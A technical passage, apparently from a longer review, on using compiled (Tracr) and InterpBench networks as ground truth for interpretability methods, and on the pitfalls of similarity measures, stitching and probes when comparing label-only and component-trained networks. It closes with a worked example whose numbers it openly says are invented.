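Two layers do nothing and exist only because the architecture alternates between attention and MLP layers. In the second attention layer, Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and the others a score of 0, so after the softmax the unselected positions have almost zero weight. At the letter "c", the three selected positions each get a weight of 1/3. Their values of `is_x` are 1, 0 and 0, so the result is 1/3.

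### What the experimenter knows about a compiled network

Component labels specify what concept units should output, but they don't prevent leakage or keep hidden layers the same across seeds. In the compiled network, the value along the `is_x` direction at each position is always exactly 0 or 1 and depends only on the token at that position. Compiling the same program again gives the same weights.

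An experimenter can also compile two networks that give the same answers in different ways. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) does this for detecting an "a" followed by a "b". One program checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current letter is "b", then combines the results. The other uses a single joint rule. A component-trained reference is supposed to reveal this same difference in a label-only network, but with the compiled pair the experimenter already knows which method each network uses. The paper uses the two networks to test its measure of internal structure on all 30 sequences of up to four letters. On each task, the compiler's pair of features scored better than 500 random alternatives, although a different set of random alternatives tied with it at the final output.

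A linear probe for "the current letter is b" would not distinguish these two networks. Tracr never erases the input from the residual stream, so the probe would be perfectly accurate in every layer of both networks, whether or not the network computes that component as a separate step.

For the same reason, a whole layer of a compiled network is an imperfect reference. In the token-counting network, 12 of the 14 directions still hold the input at the last layer, so a CKA score for the whole layer would mostly reflect the input. The comparison should include only the directions for the variables of interest.

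### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. Tracr reserves directions for each variable in every layer, even if only one layer uses them, and aligns each direction with a single unit. Trained networks use their capacity more fully and often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap (superposition).

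RASP also limits which algorithms an experimenter can compile. Its attention patterns either select a position or don't, and its programs can't output a probability for each possible next token the way language models do. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists several standard parts of current language models that break Tracr's assumptions, including layers that normalise the residual stream. The paper instead compiles exact circuits directly into pretrained language models. This puts a known mechanism inside a realistic network, but the mechanisms in the rest of the network remain unknown.

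### Compressing a compiled network

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by forcing their variables to share directions. They used one matrix $W$ to map the original residual stream to a smaller one, and its transpose to map back whenever a layer needed its input. They trained only $W$ and left all other weights fixed. For an input $x$, the loss was

$$\ell\big(f(x),\hat f_W(x)\big)+\sum_i \lVert h_i(x)-\hat h_{W,i}(x)\rVert^2$$

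where $f$ is the original network's output, $h_i$ is the output of its layer $i$, and the hats mark the compressed network. The second term rewards the compressed network for computing the same thing at every layer.

The token-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. In a version with 8 dimensions, the important variables (`is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input direction for "x") mostly kept their own dimensions. The directions for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, disappeared, and the directions for positions overlapped. `is_x` also partly overlapped with the input direction for "x", which carries almost the same information. Instead keeping the 8 directions of greatest variance did not single out the important variables in this way.

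A second network, which sorts numbers, was less faithful to its program. After compression it sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. The original used one direction for each possible target position, while the compressed network apparently stored the target position as a single number. Training produced this different encoding even though the loss penalised differences from the original at every layer. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the program therefore no longer described the network exactly.

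### InterpBench

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train networks from scratch, using the compiled network as a guide. They aim to preserve its circuit, meaning the attention heads and feed-forward layers that produce the output and the connections between them. They assign each part of this circuit to a part of the new network, which has extra attention heads that should not affect the output.

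Their method relies on swapping activations. The experimenter runs a network on a base input $b$ but gives one part the activations it would have on a source input $s$. Suppose the base is "x a c x", the source is "a a x a", and the experimenter swaps `is_x`. Its values become 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the compiled network outputs 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4. If the new network has the same circuit, it should give the same output when the experimenter swaps the part that corresponds to `is_x`.

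Write $H(b;V\leftarrow s)$ for the compiled network's output after a swap of variable $V$, and $T(b;P\leftarrow s)$ for the new network's output after a swap of part $P$. If $P_V$ is the part assigned to $V$, $U$ is a part outside the circuit, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$, the three losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{match}}&=\ell\big(T(b;P_V\leftarrow s),\,H(b;V\leftarrow s)\big)\\
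L_{\text{strict}}&=\ell\big(T(b;U\leftarrow s),\,y_b\big)\\
L_{\text{behaviour}}&=\ell\big(T(b),\,y_b\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss to an earlier method. Without it, a network could give the right outputs and pass every swap within the circuit while parts outside the circuit still influenced the result. This happened in the networks they trained with the earlier method.

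Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 come from compiled programs, and one implements a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers identified by hand in GPT-2. That circuit handles indirect object identification, such as completing "John gave an apple to" with "Mary" when the sentence mentions both names. Gupta and colleagues' main evaluation covers 16 of the compiled programs.

The new weights are much closer to those of a normally trained network. For the token-counting task, Gupta and colleagues compared each network's weight distribution with that of a normally trained network using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for theirs.

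### How well the networks match their circuits

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they passed every swap, inside and outside the circuit, on validation data. On test data, swapping a part outside the circuit almost never changed the output. The worst case was a part of the token-counting network, where swapping changed the output 9% of the time. Replacing a part's activations with their average gave similar results.

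Other checks were less favourable. In one network, setting a single part outside the circuit to zero changed the output every time. Gupta and colleagues concede that some circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that researchers widely regard this test as unreliable because it can produce activations the network never has in normal use.

They also replaced all outside parts with their averages at once. Accuracy then ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks. In the token-counting network, no output stayed within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and about 84% stayed within 0.25. This too may be an effect of unusual activations, but training had swapped only one outside part at a time, so other parts could have learned to compensate. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside parts together for the 69 networks they added later.

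Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a part holds only its variable. For example, the leaky unit for $c_1$ outputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 or 0.1 depending on both components. If the next layer rounds this output, swapping in the unit's output from another input has exactly the same effect as swapping in the true $c_1$. The unit then passes every test, but a probe can still read $c_2$ from it. The training losses control only how a part affects the output, so an InterpBench network gives weaker ground truth for probes than a compiled one.

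### How circuit-finding methods scored

Circuit-finding methods aim to identify which of a network's connections matter for a given task, and Gupta and colleagues tested five. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of changing each connection, and EAP-IG averages gradients over several steps between two inputs to improve the estimate. Subnetwork probing learns which parts of the network to keep, and they tested two versions, one that scores whole components and one that scores connections.

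ACDC did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG. It clearly outperformed subnetwork probing on whole components ($p\approx0.0004$), although earlier tests on circuits found by hand had shown no clear difference between the two.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the five methods on 16 known circuits, 15 of them from InterpBench. They measured each method's AUC for ranking true connections above false ones, and also how accurate it was when it could choose no more connections than the true circuit has. The table gives medians:

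| Method | AUC | Chosen connections that are right | True connections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 60% | 59% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 50% | 47% |
| Subnetwork probing, whole parts | 0.848 | 50% | 36% |

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and its own method on 16 InterpBench networks. Between 72% and 81% of the errors were missed connections. ACDC had an AUC of 0.98 but still missed over 40% of the true connections at the right circuit size. The median circuit contains only 5.7% of the network's connections, so if even a small share of the false connections rank highly, they can displace many true ones.

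The benchmark is less varied than its size suggests, because 48 of its 86 networks have circuits identical to those of eight others. Tan and colleagues excluded these 48, along with one network whose released version was defective. Training a realistic network to follow a known circuit is also still unreliable. When they applied the InterpBench training procedure to 30 more programs, 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs.

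Many of the circuits are also very small. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled the role of all 163 parts in 84 InterpBench circuits, an average of fewer than two per circuit. They gave each circuit to an AI agent, which ran experiments to work out what the parts do. Depending on the language model used, the agent put 67–79% of the parts in the right category and described the overall task correctly in 25–83% of cases.

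### Whether success carries over to learned networks

A method that works on a compiled network may depend on features that trained networks lack, such as variables that line up with single units. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled networks a "minimum bar". They suggest rotating the residual stream, which keeps the algorithm but mixes the variables across units. More realistic weights also make interpretation harder. On most tasks, ACDC did at least as well on the compiled network as on its more realistic InterpBench counterpart, so results from compiled networks alone are probably too optimistic.

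Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested the same methods on a network with a known circuit and on ordinary language models. All the results below are for indirect object identification. The first column is the AUC for finding the true connections. The others show how far the behaviour of the selected circuits was from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, with 0 the best score:

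| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Llama-3.1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

EAP-IG was the best method on the known circuit and did very well on the language models. But exact patching, which measures the effect of changing each connection instead of estimating it, was worse than random on the known circuit but the best method on GPT-2. Information flow routes, which compares the outputs and inputs of connected parts without changing anything, did nearly as well as EAP on the known circuit but worse than random on Llama.

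These reversals don't prove that the methods behave differently on learned networks, because the two kinds of score measure different things. A circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour without being the one the network uses. When Tan and colleagues computed both kinds of score on the same 16 known circuits, subnetwork probing on connections preserved the network's behaviour almost as well as ACDC (0.047 against 0.043) but was much worse at finding the true connections.

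For a language model, there is usually no true circuit to check a method against. Gupta and colleagues tested the hand-identified circuit in GPT-2 by swapping activations. Swapping those of parts inside the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for parts outside it, but some outside parts had larger effects than some inside ones. If a method were scored against this circuit, any errors in the circuit would lower the method's score even where the method was right.

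Failure on a known circuit is not conclusive either. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks will not work on large ones, but EAP did poorly in their tests and scored well on Llama and in Tan and colleagues' rerun. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had unusually small gradients, perhaps because they had trained the networks until they passed every swap. Small gradients would hurt methods that rely on them, so EAP's poor result may come from how the networks were trained.

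The case for transfer is stronger if ordinary training produces similar algorithms. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, reverse Tracr's process by rewriting a trained transformer as a RASP program, then search for a small part of the program that reproduces the transformer's behaviour. They often recovered simple, readable programs from small transformers that had learned to handle sequences longer than those in training. This is good evidence that some learned networks resemble compiled ones in their algorithm, though not necessarily in their weights. But the tasks were algorithmic and well suited to RASP, so the result is much weaker evidence about a network that recognises birds from photographs.

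## Comparing a label-only network with a component-trained one

Nobody can write a program for recognising birds in photographs, so a compiled network can't serve as the standard for a bird classifier. The experimenter has to train a reference network on the component attributes and measure how similar its activations are to the classifier's. Both high and low similarity scores will have several possible explanations.

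A high score may mean that the label-only network learned the components, but it can have other causes. The reference may also encode the label, as any accurate label-only network does. Both networks may preserve the similarities between the input images, as untrained networks do. Or the score may depend mainly on one easy component, so that it is high even if the label-only network hasn't learned the others.

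A low score may mean that the label-only network found a shortcut. It may also come from a quirk of one reference network, such as leakage that other runs don't share, or from ordinary variation between seeds. Even networks that compute the same function can score low if their activations are arranged differently, as with the two XOR networks described earlier, whose CKA was 0.20.

### Published comparisons

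Few studies have made this comparison directly. Koh and colleagues fitted probes to label-only networks but did not measure how similar their layers were to those of a concept bottleneck model. The closest match is an experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* by Hermann and Lampinen, which used an easy and a hard feature. Networks trained on both features closely resembled networks that needed only the easy one, as measured by RSA, which compares the distances between inputs in each network. A label-only network can therefore closely resemble the reference while lacking one of two components.

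In the image experiments, networks trained on one feature, such as shape, resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on a different feature. A label-only network that relies on the wrong feature could therefore score lower against the reference than an untrained network.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a similar but larger comparison in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*. They rendered up to 100 million images of objects at random positions and angles, then trained networks with the same architecture to predict either an object's category or spatial properties such as its position, distance and rotation. These properties aren't components of the category, but the comparison is otherwise well controlled, because the networks were trained on the same images and differed only in what they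 had to predict.

In early and middle layers, networks trained on different targets were often as similar in CKA as two seeds trained on the same target. They diverged in the late layers, and networks trained on rotation diverged most. Some of the similarity was real, because the networks also learned about properties they weren't trained to predict. For example, networks trained only on distance represented category better in their middle layers when their training images varied more in category. Xie and colleagues also think that current measures for comparing networks with brains probably miss subtle differences between such networks.

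A match in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence about what a network learned from its labels, because training on almost any target might have produced it. The late layers are more informative. In the networks trained on category, varying position more during training made the last two layers less sensitive to position, even though it improved the representation of position in earlier layers.

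### Why a jointly trained reference is a poor choice

Joint training gives the most accurate CBMs, but it makes them less suitable as the reference because it trains the concept units on the label as well. Any label information these units pick up makes them more similar to a label-only network.

In the two-component example, suppose that each unit of a joint reference outputs its component plus half the label. The unit for $c_1$ then outputs 0 when neither component is true, 0.5 when only $c_2$ is, and 1.5 when $c_1$ is. A threshold of 1 still gives $c_1$ correctly every time. The table shows the CKA between three versions of the reference and two layers that a label-only network might have:

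| Layer of the label-only network | Clean reference | Half the label added | Whole label added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds only the label | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Holds both components separately | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

With the whole label added, the layer that has lost the components looks more like the reference than the layer that has kept them. Component accuracy is 100% in all three versions, so it can't reveal this problem.

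When the reference is trained without the label, training no longer rewards this error. But this can't reduce the 0.47 to zero, because the true components themselves carry some information about the label. On CUB, the 112 voted attributes together identify the species, so even a reference without this error contains as much information about the label as an ideal label-only network.

### What similarity measures miss

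A good similarity measure should give a high score to two copies of a model trained from different random seeds, and a lower one when a representation loses something important. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested CKA and two other measures against both criteria, using the language model BERT. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds directions in two layers whose activations correlate, and is unaffected by differences in scale between those directions. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

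According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. CKA was much better at recognising that the two seventh layers correspond, and Procrustes came in between. Ding and colleagues then deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance, until the measured change exceeded the difference between two seeds. Before any deletion, a probe for the sentiment of a sentence was 80% accurate, where chance is 50%:

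| Measure | Directions deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA was the least sensitive to the choice of seed, but it also failed to detect the largest loss, because the directions of greatest variance dominate its formula. Low sensitivity to seed isn't always desirable. Copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed ranged from 0% to almost 60% accuracy on one set of unusual test sentences, and PWCCA and Procrustes tracked these differences in accuracy better than CKA.

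RSA has a similar weakness. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums were less similar to each other, as measured by RSA, than either was to a network that computed only easy features. So if a reference has to represent hard components, a label-only network that also represents them may score lower than one that doesn't.

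The images themselves can also raise the score, because photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise, and got a CKA of 0.99. A pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy reached only 0.95. Cui and colleagues then used linear regression to remove the part of each network's similarities that pixel similarity predicts. After this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

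They also tested whether pairs of networks trained on two different image datasets were more similar than random pairs. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected CKA detected every trained pair, while ordinary CKA detected between none and 28%, depending on how they had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, neither version detected more than 4%. The measure may have failed there, but the networks had learned different categories, so their later layers may really have differed.

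Similarity can also be too low for reasons unrelated to what the networks compute. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four units whose preferred directions on a circle are 90 degrees apart. If all four preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees, a linear readout can still recover every direction exactly. But on four test directions spaced 90 degrees apart, the CKA between the original and rotated versions is only 0.82. The paper's proof covers tasks in which no direction is special. Yes/no components usually single out particular inputs, so it is unclear how often this problem would affect a component-trained reference.

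No measure avoids all these problems. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 measures through six tests with known answers. Two of the tests are close to what an experimenter needs here. One checks whether a measure can separate networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on partly or fully random ones, and the other whether it can separate networks that rely on an artificial shortcut to different degrees. In the main examples, CKA scored a perfect 1.00 on both tests for an image classifier, but only 0.59 and 0.38 for BERT. The benchmark covers only last hidden layers. An experimenter should therefore first test a measure on networks with known differences, using the same type of network and the same layer as in the planned comparison.

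The measured similarity also depends on the test inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which CKA failed to show that two networks used different features. The similarity dropped drastically on synthetic inputs in which features no longer occurred together as usual. If black wings and black heads always occur together in the test photographs, a network that uses the wing and one that uses the head may look the same.

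### An untrained network that seemed to match the brain

Neuroscientists use RSA to compare networks with brain scans, but the result can depend heavily on baselines and preprocessing. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared small image networks with scans of three people who had viewed the same 720 images. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, the RSA correlation was 0.022 for a conventionally trained network and 0.053 for an untrained one. Without the untrained network as a baseline, the trained network's score could have been taken as evidence that learning had made it more like the brain. Image brightness alone, a single number per image, scored 0.054, about the same as the untrained network.

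The untrained network's lead disappeared when the test images had the same low resolution as the training images. In a follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), Leutenegger varied the distance measure and the normalisation. Of 28 distinct analyses, 5 favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured the trained one and 14 favoured neither. Leutenegger also fitted a linear model to predict the brain responses from each network's activations. The trained network did better on this test, and again for all eight people in a second dataset.

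The untrained network's lead came from a response pattern that all the images share. If the researcher doesn't subtract this pattern, the similarity between two brain responses depends mostly on how strongly each image activates V1 overall. The untrained network's similarities depended on overall strength even more than the trained network's did. In the second dataset, the untrained network led by 0.116 with the shared pattern left in, and removing the effect of overall strength changed that lead to −0.009.

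This error does not affect CKA, which subtracts each unit's mean by definition, but it can affect RSA based on correlation distance unless the experimenter subtracts the means first. Outperforming an untrained network is also a weak test. In both of Leutenegger's datasets, a simple description of each image's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks did.

In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found cases in which pretrained and untrained networks predicted brain responses about equally well but captured different aspects of them. They used predictions from other people's brains as a standard, much as an experimenter here would use references with other seeds. A single score for a whole layer could similarly fail to show which components a label-only network has learned, so testing each component separately is better.

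### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The experimenter connects the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B through a small linear layer and trains only that layer. When the combined network is as accurate as B, many researchers conclude that A and B represent similar information.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this conclusion doesn't follow. They trained one network on plain coloured squares and another on grey handwritten digits, then stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the connection to assign each colour to a digit class. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, although the squares contain no digits. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task. Stitching also worked when they replaced the colour network with ten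 clusters of random noise. A linear layer can move ten well-separated clusters almost anywhere, including to the positions where the digit network represents its ten digits.

A label-only network that separates the classes well could therefore pass a stitching test without representing any components. Training the connection for task accuracy can also make other layers look more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself, according to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). The paper recommends training the connection to reproduce the second network's activations instead.

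Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, also check whether the second network treats inputs as equivalent when the first one does. They generate inputs that look like noise but produce almost the same activations in the first network as real images do, and train the connection on those inputs. This distinguishes networks that rely on different cues but score as similar under ordinary stitching. A simpler precaution, from *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), is to also stitch from an untrained network, which shows how much the connection can learn by itself.

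### Controls and the errors they catch

Training several references from different seeds shows how much they differ from one another. A label-only network can't be expected to match a reference more closely than the references match each other, so without this comparison an experimenter could mistake ordinary variation for missing components.

Untrained networks with the same architecture show how much similarity comes from the images and the architecture alone. Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments show that trained networks can score lower than untrained ones, but a label-only network that doesn't score higher provides no evidence of learned components.

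The experimenter can also train a reference on shuffled component labels. Shuffling them among all the images, as Park did with CBMs, leaves nothing to learn except how common each component is, unless the network memorises the images. Any similarity to this reference comes from training on the same images and not from the components' meaning. The experimenter can instead shuffle component labels only among images with the same task label. In the two-component example, the best output for $c_1$ is then 2/3 when the label is true and 0 when it is false. This reference contains only label information, so it shows how much similarity the label alone can produce. On CUB, shuffling within a species changes nothing, because all its birds already share the same voted attributes. Similarity due to attributes therefore can't be separated from similarity due to species on that dataset.

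A probe trained to detect a component may detect the label instead. To check, the experimenter leaves one combination of components out of the probe's training data and tests the probe on that combination. Suppose the experimenter leaves out the images where only $c_2$ is true. In the remaining images, $c_1$ and the label always agree, so a probe on a layer that holds only the label gets all its training images right and all the omitted ones wrong. The probe could also rely on the label in a layer that encodes $c_1$ separately, if the label signal is strong. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test, leaving out the images where only $c_1$ is true instead. The label does not determine $c_1$ in this training set, so the probe has to use other information.

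To find out whether the network uses a component, which these tests don't show, the experimenter changes the activations and observes the effect on the label prediction. One such edit subtracts the average activation difference between images with both components and images with only $c_2$, which should remove $c_1$. The label prediction should then become false if only $c_1$ was true and stay true if both components were.

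The table shows how three idealised layers would do on these tests:

| The layer holds | CKA with a clean reference | CKA with a label-only reference | Probe for $c_1$, all combinations | Probe, missing combination ($c_2$ only) | Edit that removes $c_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 0.47 | 1.00 | 75% | 0% | No effect |
| Only the sum $c_1+c_2$ | 0.71 | 0.67 | 75% | 0% | Works |
| Both components separately | 1.00 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% | Works |

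The label-only reference is the network trained on component labels shuffled within each task label. The ordinary probe doesn't distinguish the first two layers, nor does the edit distinguish the last two. CKA with a clean reference separates all three here, but only because these layers contain nothing else. In an earlier example, a layer that held both components at very different scales also scored 0.71.

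### A worked case with invented numbers

All the numbers in this case are invented. An experimenter has images with two independent components and a label that is true if either component is. She trains label-only networks and references on these images, without using the label for the references, and compares their last hidden layers. She then adds one control at a time:

| What she adds | Invented result | Reading at that point |
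|---|---|---|
| One label-only network and one reference | CKA of 0.81 | The network has probably learned the components |
| Five of each | Average of 0.81, and 0.84 between references | It is almost as close as another reference would be |
| Five untrained networks | 0.72 with the references | Most of the score needs no training |
| References with component labels shuffled within each task label | 0.80 with the label-only networks | The label alone could explain the rest |
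| Probes for $c_1$ | 76% right on all combinations, but 8% and 11% on the two missing combinations | The layer doesn't encode $c_1$ separately |
| Edits that remove $c_1$ | Label correct for 93% of images with only $c_1$ and 90% of images with both | The layer holds more than the label |

After the second step, the experimenter's result looks publishable. She has used several seeds, and the label-only networks' similarity to the references (0.81) is within 0.03 of the references' similarity to each other (0.84). The comparison with untrained networks (0.72) weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, because 0.81 is still three-quarters of the way from 0.72 to 0.84. The shuffled references weaken it more, because the label-only networks resemble them almost as much as they resemble the real ones, even though the shuffled references contain no information about which component is true.

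The edits show that the networks have learned more than the label, though the probe results alone might lead her to conclude otherwise. The probes are 76% accurate, which is about what the label alone would allow, while the same probes on the references are at least 97% accurate on the missing combinations. But removing $c_1$ made the label false for images with one true component and left it true for images with two. This could not happen in a layer that held only the label, because both groups would have the same activations. The results fit the middle row of the previous table. The networks add up the evidence for the two components and don't record which one was true.

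Other results would have supported the first reading, even with the same initial CKA of 0.81. If the label-only networks had had a CKA of 0.60 with the shuffled references, and the probes had been 95% accurate on both missing combinations, the experimenter could have concluded that the networks encode $c_1$ separately. She would still have had to run the same tests for $c_2$.
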